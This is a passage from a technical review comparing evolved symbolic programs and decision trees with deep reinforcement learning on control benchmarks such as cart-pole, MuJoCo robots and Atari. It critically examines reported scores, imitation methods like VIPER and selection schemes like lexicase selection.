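On mountain car, choosing between direct search and imitation made little difference. Even the one-variable policy $a = v$ reaches the top of the hill, so an imitation of the network can be quite inaccurate and still succeed.

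On cart-pole, the ten runs of direct search produced almost the same equations. They used the same variables in similar ratios, and often differed only by a factor that multiplied the whole formula. The equations from the imitation runs varied much more. Hein and colleagues suggest that the network's outputs may be highly non-linear, which would make them hard to reproduce in a short formula. If so, imitation was the harder problem because it had to copy one particular policy, while direct search could use any policy that kept the pole up.

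The industrial benchmark was the hardest task, but the evolved equations again had parts in common. For example, the formula for changing the shift always combined the load with the shift setting from two to four steps earlier.

It is hard to judge from the cart-pole penalties how well any of the policies balances the pole. With the published rewards, a horizon of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.97, an episode that fails immediately receives a penalty of about 31.7, while one that keeps the pole up but never reaches the target zone receives at most 3.2. A penalty of 27.1 would mean that most episodes failed, yet Hein and colleagues describe it as the score of a successful policy. Perhaps no policy could have kept the pole up from most of the starting states, or the scoring differed from the published description. The comparison between methods still holds if all of them were scored in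 the same way.

The figure of 165.5 for the industrial benchmark appears to be an average per step. The penalty in that task is consumption plus three times fatigue. In the training data, mean consumption was about 166 and mean fatigue about 37.5, so the average penalty was about 279.

### Why a close copy can fail

Suppose a network acts as the teacher, and let $\pi^*$ be its policy and $\pi$ the copy. Write $V_t^*(s)$ for the return that the teacher would collect from state $s$ at step $t$. Write $Q_t^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ once in that state and then giving control back to the teacher. The difference between their returns $R$ from the same starting state is

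$$R(\pi^*)-R(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\left[V_t^*(s_t)-Q_t^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

Each term is the cost of one departure from the teacher's behaviour. The average is over the states that the *copy* visits.

Ordinary regression minimises the difference between the formula's action and the network's, regardless of how much that difference affects performance. Hein and colleagues measured it only in states that the network visited. An early mistake by the formula may lead to a state unlike any in the data, where the formula has to extrapolate. Its next action may then be worse and take it further from the data. On cart-pole this can happen quickly, because a leaning pole tips further unless the cart corrects it.

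Errors can build up in another way on the industrial benchmark, because its actions are changes to the controls. The simulator multiplies the change in gain by 10, so if a formula's output for the gain is consistently 0.1 too high, the gain drifts upwards by 1 unit per step relative to the teacher's setting. Over a 100-step episode, that adds up to 100 units, the full range of the control, unless another part of the formula corrects it. The group also fitted the three controls separately, so the search did not test whether the three formulas worked together.

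Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct an extreme case in which the policy with fewer wrong actions earns less reward. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with nine steps on each side, though the construction works for any length. The agent earns 30 by moving down from the position one step before the left end, or 29.5 by reaching the right end. The best policy goes left eight times and then down. A copy that always goes left agrees with it on nine of its ten moves but misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees on nine of its ten moves but earns 29.5.

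### Overfitting to the world model

Surprisingly, the network policy in Hein's experiments outperformed most evolved equations on the world model but did worse than them on the real dynamics. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted the world model by learning to exploit the model's errors.

A policy's score on a world model reflects both its true quality and the model's mistakes. Training keeps changes that raise the score, and some of them raise it only because the model is wrong. For example, the model might predict that a certain push stops a falling pole when the pole would actually keep falling. A flexible policy can learn to steer into such states. The cart-pole network has about 170 adjustable weights, while an equation of complexity 11 has only a few constants, so the equation is less able to fit particular errors. Equations can still exploit the model's errors,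 however, because evolution also tried about a million candidates on the same world model.

The reversal in ranking fits this account but does not prove it. The final test changed the starting states as well as the dynamics, so the network may have performed poorly only because the starts were unfamiliar. Testing every policy from the new starting states on the old world model would help separate the two explanations. The group also ran genetic programming ten times per task but reports one network policy per task, and a network from another training run might have generalised better.

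If the network did overfit, imitation was at a further disadvantage. Even a perfect copy of the cart-pole network would have incurred the same penalty as the network on the real dynamics, and the directly evolved equations of complexity 11 or more incurred a lower one.

These results are weaker evidence about deep reinforcement learning in general because the networks were small. The cart-pole network had the same two small hidden layers as the mountain car network, and the industrial policy used three networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units. The "real dynamics" were also software, so the experiments tested whether a policy still worked when moved from a learned simulator to the simulator that had produced its data. That is a smaller change than moving to a physical cart and pole.

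### Imitation with corrections from the teacher

Hein's imitation data came only from the network's own episodes, but the set-up did not require this. The copy could have controlled the world model while the network supplied the action it would have taken in each state. DAGGER (dataset aggregation), an older algorithm, works this way. Bastani and colleagues developed it into VIPER, which extracts decision trees from trained networks.

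In the first round, VIPER records the teacher's actions, fits a decision tree to them, and puts the tree in control. The tree makes mistakes and reaches states that the teacher would have avoided. VIPER adds those states to the data, along with the action the teacher would take in each. It then fits a new tree to all the data and repeats the process. Finally, it keeps the tree that performs best in a separate test.

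VIPER also gives priority to states where a mistake would be expensive. It resamples the data so that each state appears in proportion to

$$V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

which is the return that the worst possible action would throw away. If a pole is about to fall, the wrong push may forfeit all the remaining reward, so that state gets a large weight. A state in which any push is acceptable gets a small one.

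VIPER was very successful on the simpler tasks. For the Atari game Pong, the teacher was a deep Q-network that won every point in 50 games, for an average score of 21. Bastani and colleagues gave VIPER's tree seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, so it did not have to find them in the image. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also averaged 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. These differences suggest that many of the decisions in a DAGGER tree hardly matter.

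On a version of cart-pole with two possible pushes, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) matched the network's perfect score of 200. Bastani and colleagues also tried fitted Q iteration, which learns a decision tree policy without a teacher, and it reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. Their result is the opposite of Hein's, but neither study compares the best versions of direct search and imitation, because Hein's imitation learned only from the teacher's episodes and Bastani's direct method did not use evolution.

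Small trees also made it possible to find and repair a fault. On a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then ran an automatic prover, which found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. They examined the case by hand and added one node at the top of the tree. The prover confirmed that the repaired tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

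Imitation also lets an engineer choose a teacher for qualities that the return does not measure. Bastani's cart-pole network earned a perfect return for keeping the pole above a given height, but neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable in the engineering sense, which requires the pole to settle towards upright. The group then used a standard method from control theory as the teacher and extracted another three-node tree, with a linear formula at each leaf. They proved this tree stable in a small region around the upright position, using a close approximation of the cart-pole's physics. Direct search would have required them to write stability into the fitness function to get the same result.

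Imitation gave a less readable policy on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The extracted tree scored 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes. If the tree were perfectly balanced, a person could trace one decision through about 13 tests. To read the whole policy, they would have to work through nearly 5,000 leaves. The result is strong evidence that a tree can imitate a network on a harder robotic task, though it does little to show that a person could understand the tree.

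Smaller trees of the same quality may exist, since VIPER does not search for the smallest one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not optimally balance size and performance. The form of the program also matters. *MoËT* (2019) combines several small "expert" trees and gets better results than VIPER on Lunar Lander and on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards. In some of its best models, the experts are two trees of depth 0, each a single leaf that does not test the observation, so understanding the policy requires reading the part of the model that chooses between them.

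### Learning small trees directly

A more recent comparison again favours direct training, though with gradients instead of evolution. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. A tree's tests are all-or-nothing, so a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect and gives no gradient. Their method, SYMPOL, rounds the output of a smooth curve to a yes-or-no decision when the tree acts, but uses the gradient of the unrounded curve to update the tree.

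One experiment compared SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly, with a tree fitted to a trained neural network. The task was Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright. The network learned the task, but the tree extracted from it performed much worse, a gap called information loss. SYMPOL avoids this gap because the tree that collects reward in training is the final policy. It also avoids the similar loss that occurs in "soft" decision trees, which blend several branches during training and become ordinary trees only at the end.

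Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes across all their tasks, and contrast this with the 1,000 nodes of VIPER's trees. That comparison makes imitation look worse than it has to, since the size a tree needs also depends on the task, and VIPER needed only three nodes for cart-pole. SYMPOL's main advantage is that it accounts for the tree's limited size from the start of training, whereas imitation starts from a network, which can learn a policy that no 50-node tree could copy.

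SYMPOL still uses a neural network as its critic, the part that estimates future return during training. The critic is not needed after training, so it does not make the finished policy harder to read.

### Using a network without copying its actions

Other methods also use a neural network to guide the search but select policies by a measure closer to the return. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) uses a recurrent neural network to generate formulas one symbol at a time and tests each formula as a policy. Training then makes the top-scoring formulas in each batch more likely and ignores the average score, because the user needs only one good formula.

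On a robot with several joints, a good formula for one joint yields very little reward while the other joints are moving at random. The group therefore starts with a trained network controlling every joint. The search replaces the network's output for the first joint with a formula while the network continues to control the others. It then does the same for each remaining joint in turn, until formulas control them all. Each formula must produce a high return in combination with the rest of the controller, but its outputs can differ from the network's.

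Across eight benchmark tasks, the resulting policies had a better average rank and average normalised return than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms. This shows that short formulas can compete when a trained network serves as temporary support, although the averages do not show how the formulas did on the hardest task.

Evolution can also use a critic. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) uses evolved programs in place of the policy network in TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm with two critics. At regular intervals, the algorithm calculates how small changes to the current program's actions would affect the critics' estimates of return. It adjusts the actions to raise those estimates, up to 50 times, and stops early if the actions have moved too far. Genetic programming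 then fits programs to the improved actions.

This is still regression on actions, but the targets are improvements on the program's own behaviour. The best program also controls the agent during training, so the data include the states it reaches. Both features deal with problems in Hein's version of imitation. A weakness of the method is that evolution will fit bad targets caused by the critics' mistakes as readily as good ones.

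In a very simple test, an agent in a square had to reach one corner without entering a forbidden area in the middle. Over five runs, the evolved programs ended with returns similar to those of ordinary TD3, although TD3 learned from fewer interactions. Genetic programming without the critics needed about ten times as many interactions as the critic-guided version. However, a 15,000-step run of the critic-guided version took about eight hours on 40 processor cores.

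One of the published programs, after simplification, is

$$a_x=-\cos(\cos y),\qquad a_y=-\left|\cos\left(\max(\cos\sqrt{y},\,x)\right)\right|$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the agent's coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The nested cosines look complicated, but both outputs stay between about −0.54 and −0.86. The simulator divides them by ten, so the program moves the agent left and down by 0.05 to 0.09 at every step, wherever it is. Deproost and colleagues list this program among those that tend to avoid the forbidden area. Yet if the agent starts at (0.8, 0.8), three steps of the formula take it to about (0.58, 0.58), which is inside. The policy that ran may have behaved differently from the printed formula, because the software adds random noise when it decodes a program and averages ten readings of it.

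*S-REINFORCE* (2023) keeps the network and fits formulas to it during training. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, so a task with two continuous actions needs four formulas, a mean and a variance for each action. The method returns both the network and the formulas, and the user chooses which to use as the controller.

### Imitation as explanation

Direct search has little information to guide it when rewards are rare. In a large maze with a reward only at the exit, almost every random program scores zero, so selection cannot favor a program that nearly got out over one that went in circles. For this reason, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) imitated a trained maze agent in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*. They wanted programs that explain the agent's behavior, so the neural network continued to choose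 its actions.

The agent sees a patch of five by five cells and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Genetic programming evolves programs to reproduce sequences of the agent's actions, starting with sequences of three. A program gets credit for a sequence only if every action is correct. When the programs succeed, or after ten generations, the sequences become longer. The next stage starts with the existing population, so it can build on earlier solutions.

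Genetic programming took about 14 minutes to work through the stretches of three to nine actions. The fastest alternative, a search that lists programs in order of probability, took 208 minutes, and a method based on an early language model for code took 534. DreamCoder, another program-writing system, was more accurate on stretches of up to 35 actions, but genetic programming reproduced stretches twice as long as DreamCoder could. None of the programs reproduces the agent's complete policy.

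Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that a program is more likely to match a short stretch of actions for the wrong reasons, by checking cells that had nothing to do with the agent's decision. With three possible actions, random choices match a given three-step stretch one time in 27, or about 37 times in a population of 1,000 programs. They match a ten-step stretch one time in 59,049, so longer stretches rule out more accidental matches. Even a long match leaves some doubt, because in a corridor, a program that checks the cell ahead and one that checks the cell beyond it may choose the same moves for many steps. To find out which cell the network relies on, a researcher would have to change one of them and see whether the network's action changes.

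## Benchmark comparisons in simulated robotic control

Most claims that evolved programs can compete with deep reinforcement learning in robotics rest on a small set of simulated runners, swimmers and hoppers. Mountain car and cart-pole need only one action per step, while a walking robot has to move several joints at once. Evolved programs often match neural networks on tasks with one or two actions per step, but they usually fall well behind on tasks with more, where some of their respectable-looking scores probably come from robots that barely move.

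### The simulated bodies

Most of the simulated robots in these benchmarks come with the MuJoCo physics engine. At each time step, the policy receives readings such as joint angles and velocities, and outputs one torque for each motorised joint.

| Body | Readings | Actions | Task | Bonus for staying up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | a chain of three links swims forward | no |
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | a jointed arm moves its tip to a target | no |
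| Hopper | 11 | 3 | a single leg hops forward | yes |
| Half cheetah | 17 | 6 | a two-legged runner moves forward | no |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | a two-legged robot walks forward | yes |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | a four-legged robot walks forward | yes |

These counts are for version 4 of the tasks. Two other common bodies come from Box2D, a simpler two-dimensional simulator: a lunar lander with two engine controls and a bipedal walker with four motorised joints.

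Because of the bonus in the last column, a hopper or walker score slightly above 1,000 is not evidence of walking. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) describes the hopper's objective as maximum forward speed without falling, but the hopper also earns one point for every step it stays up. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a hopper that stands still throughout scores about 1,000. *Code to Control* (2026) tests a system for writing control programs. The system's median return on the hopper was 1,155, yet the hopper controller the paper reports moved only 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps.

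### Tasks with one or two actions

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolved ordered lists of if-then rules for cart-pole, mountain car and Acrobot, tasks in which the policy chooses between two or three fixed pushes. The policy takes the action of the first rule whose conditions hold. Each generation had 200 rule lists. Each list played five episodes, and its fitness included a penalty for every condition it contained. The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN).

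| Task | Rule list | DQN | Training time, rule list | Training time, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | under 4 s | 63 s |
| Mountain car | −88.7 | −108.2 | under 40 s | 184 s |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | under 90 s | 509 s |

Evolution needed more experience than the DQN but was faster, because a rule list takes almost no computation to run. Five generations on cart-pole took about 5,000 episodes, while the DQN needed 360. On mountain car, evolution took about 7,000 episodes and the DQN 460. The DQN's mountain car score appears to be from when it first passed the usual success threshold of −110, so more training might have raised it. The rule-list scores come from single or "typical" runs with no measure of spread.

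The five-rule list for mountain car nearly always pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, as does the policy $a=v$, which Hein and colleagues used as their simplest example. The first rule pushes right whenever the car is moving right. If the car is not moving right, the second and fourth rules push left almost everywhere. The third rule applies only if the car is near the top of the hill and rolling back at the maximum speed, which hardly ever happens. The fifth can never run, because the fourth covers every remaining position.

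Videau (2021) tested a wider range of tasks in the master's report *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l'Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, which preceded the paper *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Videau evolved linear programs and trees, with a separate tree for each action. For each task, the baseline was the best neural network from a public collection trained with PPO, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) or A2C, an older method of the same family.

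| Task | Actions | Trees | Linear programs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | −154 | −165 | −155 |
| Mountain car, continuous push | 1 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 94.6 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1 | 9,092 | 9,090 | 9,304 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 288 | 262 | 269 |
| Hopper | 3 | 999 | 949 | 2,605 |
| Bipedal walker | 4 | 269 | 257 | 299 |
| Bipedal walker, rough ground | 4 | 9 | 11 | 247 |

The evolved policies were small. All had a complexity below 65, by a count similar to Hein's, and on most tasks they used fewer than half of the available readings. The best tree for mountain car exploited a flaw in how the software protects its functions against numerical overflow. The best policy without this exploit scored 97.6, still better than the network.

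On the harder tasks, each run produced 500 new programs per generation for 2,000 generations. Every new program played at least one episode, so each run took at least a million episodes. Videau gave more of the remaining episodes to programs that looked promising or whose scores were still uncertain. The table gives average returns for selected policies, so it doesn't show how often a run finds a good one.

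### Robots that stand still

On the Bullet hopper task, Videau's evolved policy scored 999 because it learned to stand up as efficiently as possible and never took a step. The neural network hopped and scored 2,605. Bullet and MuJoCo are different physics engines, so these scores are not interchangeable with MuJoCo scores.

The reward explains why evolution gets stuck on policies that stand still. Suppose a hopper earns one point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed in metres per second. Standing still for a full 1,000-step episode earns 1,000 points. A mutant that lunges forward at speed $v$ and falls after 100 steps earns $100(1+v)$, so it needs a speed of 9 metres per second to match that score. Early attempts at hopping are much slower, so selection removes them.

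Videau tried evolving formulas to copy the network's actions, but this gave poor policies, even with DAGGER's corrections, and the formulas became too large to read. Using closeness to the network as a second objective alongside return got the robot moving, but unsteadily.

MAP-Elites worked much better. It sorts programs into the cells of a grid by behavior, and each program competes only with others in its cell. For the hopper, the grid's three dimensions were the average angle of the leg, the average angle of the foot, and the share of time the foot touched the ground. A clumsy hopper that spends half its time in the air no longer has to outscore one that stands still, so later generations can improve on it.

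With MAP-Elites, the best tree's score on the hopper rose from 999 to 2,152, and the robot walked. The best linear program reached 1,450. On the bipedal walker, a linear program scored 299.6, compared with 299.4 for the network. The formulas stayed about as small as before. A drawback is that someone has to choose the behaviours that define the grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of behaviours. With ten intervals per behaviour, three behaviours give 1,000 cells and six give a million. In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies*, Nadizar and Wilson (2024) also name local optima as a weakness of evolving programs as graphs, and propose methods from the same family as MAP-Elites as a remedy.

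### Evolved graphs on the MuJoCo bodies

Nadizar and colleagues tested Cartesian and linear programs on eight tasks and describe the results as competitive with state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) read the scores for six of these tasks by eye from the published plots and compared them with those of neural networks. They trained SAC ten times on each task, for a million steps per run, and tested every network on 100 episodes. They took their PPO scores from a published benchmark.

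| Body | Actions | Cartesian | Linear | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 280 | 279 | 69 | 93 |
| Reacher | 2 | −68.5 | −58.5 | −3.8 | −6.6 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1,150 | 1,120 | 2,636 | 2,312 |
| Half cheetah | 6 | 6,375 | 6,389 | 11,810 | 2,308 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1,090 | 1,080 | 4,358 | 3,362 |
| Ant | 8 | 1,130 | 1,210 | 5,255 | 2,327 |

The comparison is rough because reading values from plots introduces error and the two groups may have used different versions of the simulator. *Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, the study's project page, offers code in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, while Vincze's group trained its networks on version 4 of the standard tasks. The effect could be large for the reacher, whose return sums penalties for being away from the target, so an equally accurate arm gets a much worse total if its episodes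 last longer.

The hopper, walker and ant scores all lie between 1,080 and 1,210, just above what each robot would earn by standing still for 1,000 steps, so the scores alone are no evidence that the programs had learned to walk. Some robots may have moved well for a while and then fallen, which can give the same total. The project page has a video titled "Flying hopper with CGP", so at least one hopper presumably left the ground.

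The swimmer and half cheetah get no bonus for standing, so their scores are more informative. On the swimmer, the evolved programs earned three to four times as much reward as the networks, though Vincze and colleagues found that every version of SAC did poorly there. On the half cheetah, the programs earned nearly three times as much as PPO but only 54% as much as SAC. Whether the programs are competitive with deep reinforcement learning therefore depends on which algorithm is the baseline.

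### Does the number of actions decide the result?

Vacher and colleagues summarize an earlier eight-task study, evidently the one by Nadizar's group, as showing that evolved programs equal or beat deep reinforcement learning on tasks with up to three actions but do worse on tasks with more.

The scores above fit the rule only loosely. The hopper has three actions, and both Videau's standard programs and those of Nadizar's group scored less than half as much as the SAC networks. The reacher, with two actions, also appears to break the rule, although the mismatch between simulators may explain that. Videau's best bipedal walker has four actions, yet it equalled the network. The same body with the same actions failed on rough ground, so the difficulty of the terrain matters too. The rule may still describe the original study accurately, since its networks ran under its own conditions and could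 have scored lower on the hopper than those of Vincze's group.

Even if results tracked the number of actions perfectly, it would be hard to show that the number of actions was the cause. Bodies with more joints also have more sensor readings and more ways to fall over, and most of those in the MuJoCo set earn a bonus for standing still. A cleaner test would use one body and lock some of its joints, so that only the number of actions changed.

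There is still good reason to expect extra actions to make the search harder. Suppose that one random program in 1,000 moves a given joint in a useful way. If each useful program raises the return by itself, evolution can find programs for six joints one after another, in about 6,000 attempts. If all six must be right before the return improves, the expected number of attempts is $1{,}000^6 = 10^{18}$. Real robots lie between these extremes. Swinging the hip may be useless or harmful until the knee bends at the right moment, and improving the knee program can make a hip program that worked well perform badly.

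Deep reinforcement learning has an advantage when a policy must control several joints. SAC's critic estimates how the return would change with each joint's torque, so one update can adjust all six joints in a helpful direction. Genetic programming uses a single score for the whole body, which doesn't show how much each joint contributed. Landajuela's method removes much of this difficulty by searching for one joint's formula at a time while a trained network controls the others, but that network has to be trained first.

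Sharing calculations between joints might also help. A linear program can compute a quantity, such as the phase of a stride, once and use it for several outputs. Videau tried linear programs partly for this reason but found that they did not develop shared quantities and did no better than separate trees on tasks with several actions.

Memory causes a similar problem. All the bodies above report their velocities, so a formula can act on the current readings alone. If the pole controller from earlier received only the angle $\theta$, it would have to store the previous angle $m$ and estimate the velocity from the change:

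$$a = 2\theta + \frac{\theta-m}{\Delta t},\qquad m \leftarrow \theta$$

With 40 steps per second, $\Delta t$ is 0.025 seconds. If the angle falls from 0.10125 to 0.10, the estimated velocity is −0.05 and the push is 0.15, as before. Evolution now has to find two formulas, one for the action and one for the memory. Memory improves the return only when the memory formula stores something useful in $m$, such as the angle, and the action formula uses it.

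### MAPLE on the standard half cheetah

MAPLE is an attempt to make genetic programming work with many actions by giving each joint its own linear program. Gegelati's *GECCO 2025 Artefacts*, the published code and data for the method, cover six MuJoCo tasks: ant, half cheetah, hopper, humanoid, inverted double pendulum and walker2d. Vacher and colleagues report that MAPLE generally outperformed tangled program graphs with continuous actions, and that it used smaller programs to match the performance of MATPG, which adds a decision graph.

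On the standard half cheetah task, MAPLE scored 3,622, while SAC scored more than three times as much, 11,810, in tests by Vincze's group. MAPLE ran on version 5 of the task and SAC on version 4, so the ratio is approximate, but the version difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The reward at each step is the cheetah's forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of at most 0.6 for motor use. MAPLE's cheetah therefore averaged about 4 metres per second, and SAC's about 12.

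A small network also does better than MAPLE. Vincze and colleagues trained SAC networks of several sizes, and one with 372 weights averaged 7,214 on the half cheetah. MAPLE did beat PPO, which scored 2,308, so whether the evolved programs look competitive again depends on the baseline.

### The obstacle course

Vacher and colleagues suspected that MATPG had not outperformed MAPLE because running on flat ground needs only one kind of movement, which leaves a decision graph with nothing to decide. They built a course for the half cheetah with five obstacles:

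- a wall to climb over
- a low tunnel under a cylinder, which the runner has to crouch to get through
- a "maze" in which it has to drop down, go backwards and then climb a slope
- a gap to jump
- a flight of stairs with holes in it

Each obstacle sits in its own ten-metre section, at a position that varies by up to a metre so that the runner can't memorise it. The runner gets the usual 17 readings, plus the distance to the obstacle's centre and a number that identifies the obstacle. The group dropped the penalty for using the motors because it might have taught slow learners to stay still. An episode also ends if the runner tips too far onto its back.

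The group trained MAPLE on each obstacle separately, with five runs per obstacle. MAPLE learned all five obstacles, although one of the runs on the stairs failed. Training on flat ground was almost no help with any of them. The group then ranked the obstacles by how quickly and reliably MAPLE learned them. The wall was the easiest, followed by the tunnel, the maze, the jump and the stairs.

The obstacles ranked differently in difficulty for SAC. All five SAC runs learned the tunnel quickly, and SAC generally learned the maze and stairs more slowly. Only one run learned the jump, and none learned the wall, which was the easiest obstacle for MAPLE. Vacher and colleagues suggest that SAC struggles when an obstacle calls for a new strategy. When they trained it on all the obstacles together, it solved two.

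The comparison favours MAPLE in two ways. First, the group used only obstacles that MAPLE could learn, which can create an advantage by itself. Suppose two equally good methods can each solve a random half of all possible obstacles. If a researcher keeps only the obstacles that the first method solves, that method will score 100% and the second about 50%. Second, SAC was not designed to learn several tasks at once, so its result on the full course does not show the best that deep reinforcement learning can do. This second objection does not apply to the single-obstacle runs, and SAC's failure on the wall remains a real result. It shows that the scores on flat ground do not carry over to every task with the same body.

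### Tournament and lexicase selection

The main experiment compared MAPLE and MATPG and used no neural networks. It tested each with two ways of choosing parents: tournaments based on average return, and lexicase selection, which considers the obstacles one at a time in random order.

| Runner | Wall | Stairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 40 | 370 |
| B | 60 | 370 | 215 |
| C | 400 | 250 | 325 |

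In a tournament among all three, A always wins, so the population gradually loses B's ability to climb stairs. With lexicase selection, A becomes the parent when the wall comes first and B when the stairs come first. C, the all-rounder, is never chosen. In the actual runs, runners that scored close to the best on an obstacle also remained eligible for selection. This margin depended on how widely the population's scores varied, and Vacher and colleagues made it stricter than usual.

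The group ran each of the four combinations ten times, with two, three, four and five obstacles, adding the obstacles from easiest to hardest. In the five-obstacle runs, every program played 15 episodes per generation, which totals 22,500 episodes for the MATPG population of 1,500 programs.

MATPG with lexicase selection did best in every case. On the full course, its average was more than two standard deviations above each of the others, and the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With tournament selection, MATPG did about as well as MAPLE when there were more than two obstacles, so the decision graph alone did not give it an advantage there.

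Lexicase selection improved scores on the stairs, measured on a scale where 1.0 is the average score of MAPLE runners trained only on the stairs. The best stair-climber in the population averaged 0.36 for MAPLE and 0.63 for MATPG with tournament selection, and 0.79 and 0.99 with lexicase selection. Lexicase selection preserved good specialists in both kinds of population, but MAPLE had no way to combine them, whereas MATPG's graph could use one specialist at the wall and another in the tunnel.

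The best single graph scored well below the best specialists in its own population on some obstacles. The strongest graph from all the runs scored 0.95 in the tunnel, 0.77 on the stairs and 0.74 at the wall, but only 0.32 in the maze and 0.16 at the jump. Specialists averaged 468 points at the jump, while runners trained on other obstacles got between 46 and 80 before getting stuck. If 0.16 is a fraction of the specialists' average, the graph scored about 75 points, which means it had not learned to jump.

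The graph's structure suggests why. It chooses a movement mainly from the obstacle's identifying number and the distance to its centre, and its six routing programs read only six of the 19 inputs. The jump shares a movement group with the stairs that works on the stairs but fails at the jump, and the tunnel shares one of its groups with the maze. An engineer could use this to decide where to intervene, for example by giving the jump its own movement group.

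### Could a weighted sum do as well?

Linear policies, which are weighted sums, may be good enough for many of these tasks. Mania, Guy and Recht argued this in 2018 in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method changes all the weights slightly at random, checks which changes raise the return, and moves the weights in that direction. It was competitive with deep reinforcement learning on the MuJoCo tasks.

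Several of the evolved policies are simple. Videau's best tree for cart-pole pushes right whenever $\dot\theta > -8.44\,\theta$, which means whenever $8.44\,\theta + \dot\theta$, a weighted sum of two readings, is positive. One of the best mountain car policies was $32.6\,\dot x$, a single weight times the velocity. Evolution found these formulas without help, but the results are little evidence of whether it can discover complicated behaviour.

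The hopper seems easy too. In tests by Vincze's group, a SAC network with 186 weights averaged 3,076, while one with about 70,000 weights averaged 2,636. The half cheetah separates strong policies from weak ones better. Scores there rose from 7,214 with 372 weights to 8,992 with 1,842 weights and 11,810 with about 73,000.

Vincze and colleagues' own method, SMoSE, is close to a linear policy. It trains eight linear policies and a linear rule that picks one of them at each step. It scored 2,816 on the hopper and 7,310 on the half cheetah, and beat the evolved programs on every body in the table except the swimmer. Part of its advantage may come from training with SAC, which uses a neural critic, but the finished policy consists only of weighted sums and a choice between them.

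A linear policy can be hard to read. For the half cheetah, it has 17 weights for each of six joints, or 102 in total, and nearly all of them affect every movement. For the hopper, a full linear policy written as a formula has a complexity of 43 per joint by Hein's count, or 129 for all three joints. Videau's evolved policies stayed below 65 in total. A short program that earns the same return as 102 weights is arguably a worthwhile result even on an easy task, provided the paper also reports the linear policy's score.

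This reply does not help where the evolved programs lose. Any program that can multiply by constants and add can represent a linear policy, so a limited function set can't explain why a hopper only stands. Either the size limits excluded the good policies or the search failed to find them. Videau's results with MAP-Elites suggest that the search failed, because the improved hopper formulas were about as small as those that made the hopper stand still.

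The obstacle course is a better reply because it requires more than one kind of movement. In a linear policy, the number that identifies the obstacle can only add a constant push to each joint, so the runner would respond to its joint angles the same way at the wall as in the tunnel. MATPG can switch to a different set of programs. However, Vacher and colleagues did not test a linear policy on the course, so a constant push at each joint might still be enough for some of the obstacles.

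## Experiments on Atari games

An Atari game supplies a colour picture of 33,600 pixels, while the robots compared so far supplied at most 27 readings per step. Evolved programs of at most 40 nodes have still beaten deep reinforcement learning on some Atari games, though on others they scored less than a tenth as much. Several of the wins come from strategies that hardly use the picture, and most of the comparisons are with neural networks from 2015 and 2016.

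### The games and their pixels

The Atari 2600 was a home console that went on sale in 1977. The Arcade Learning Environment, a software package from 2013, runs its games and gives a program the same screen, joystick and score that a human player would have, but no sound. The joystick's eight directions and one button allow 18 actions, including doing nothing, although some games use as few as four. The return is the final score. Most of the studies below stop a game after 18,000 frames, which is five minutes of play at 60 frames per second.

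Small programs have difficulty with pixel input because no single pixel represents an object or quantity in the game. In Pong, if a program could read the height of the ball, $b$, and of its own paddle, $p$, then $b-p$ would give it most of a policy, which is to move up when the difference is positive and down when it is negative. The decision tree that VIPER extracted for Pong took such numbers as input. On the screen, however, the ball is a small bright patch that can appear anywhere, and a formula that reads ten pixels detects it only when it crosses one of them. Convolutional networks avoid this problem by applying the same small filters at every position.

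A single frame also does not show the ball's motion, and some objects flicker between frames because the console could not draw them all at once.

### A coarse grid for program graphs

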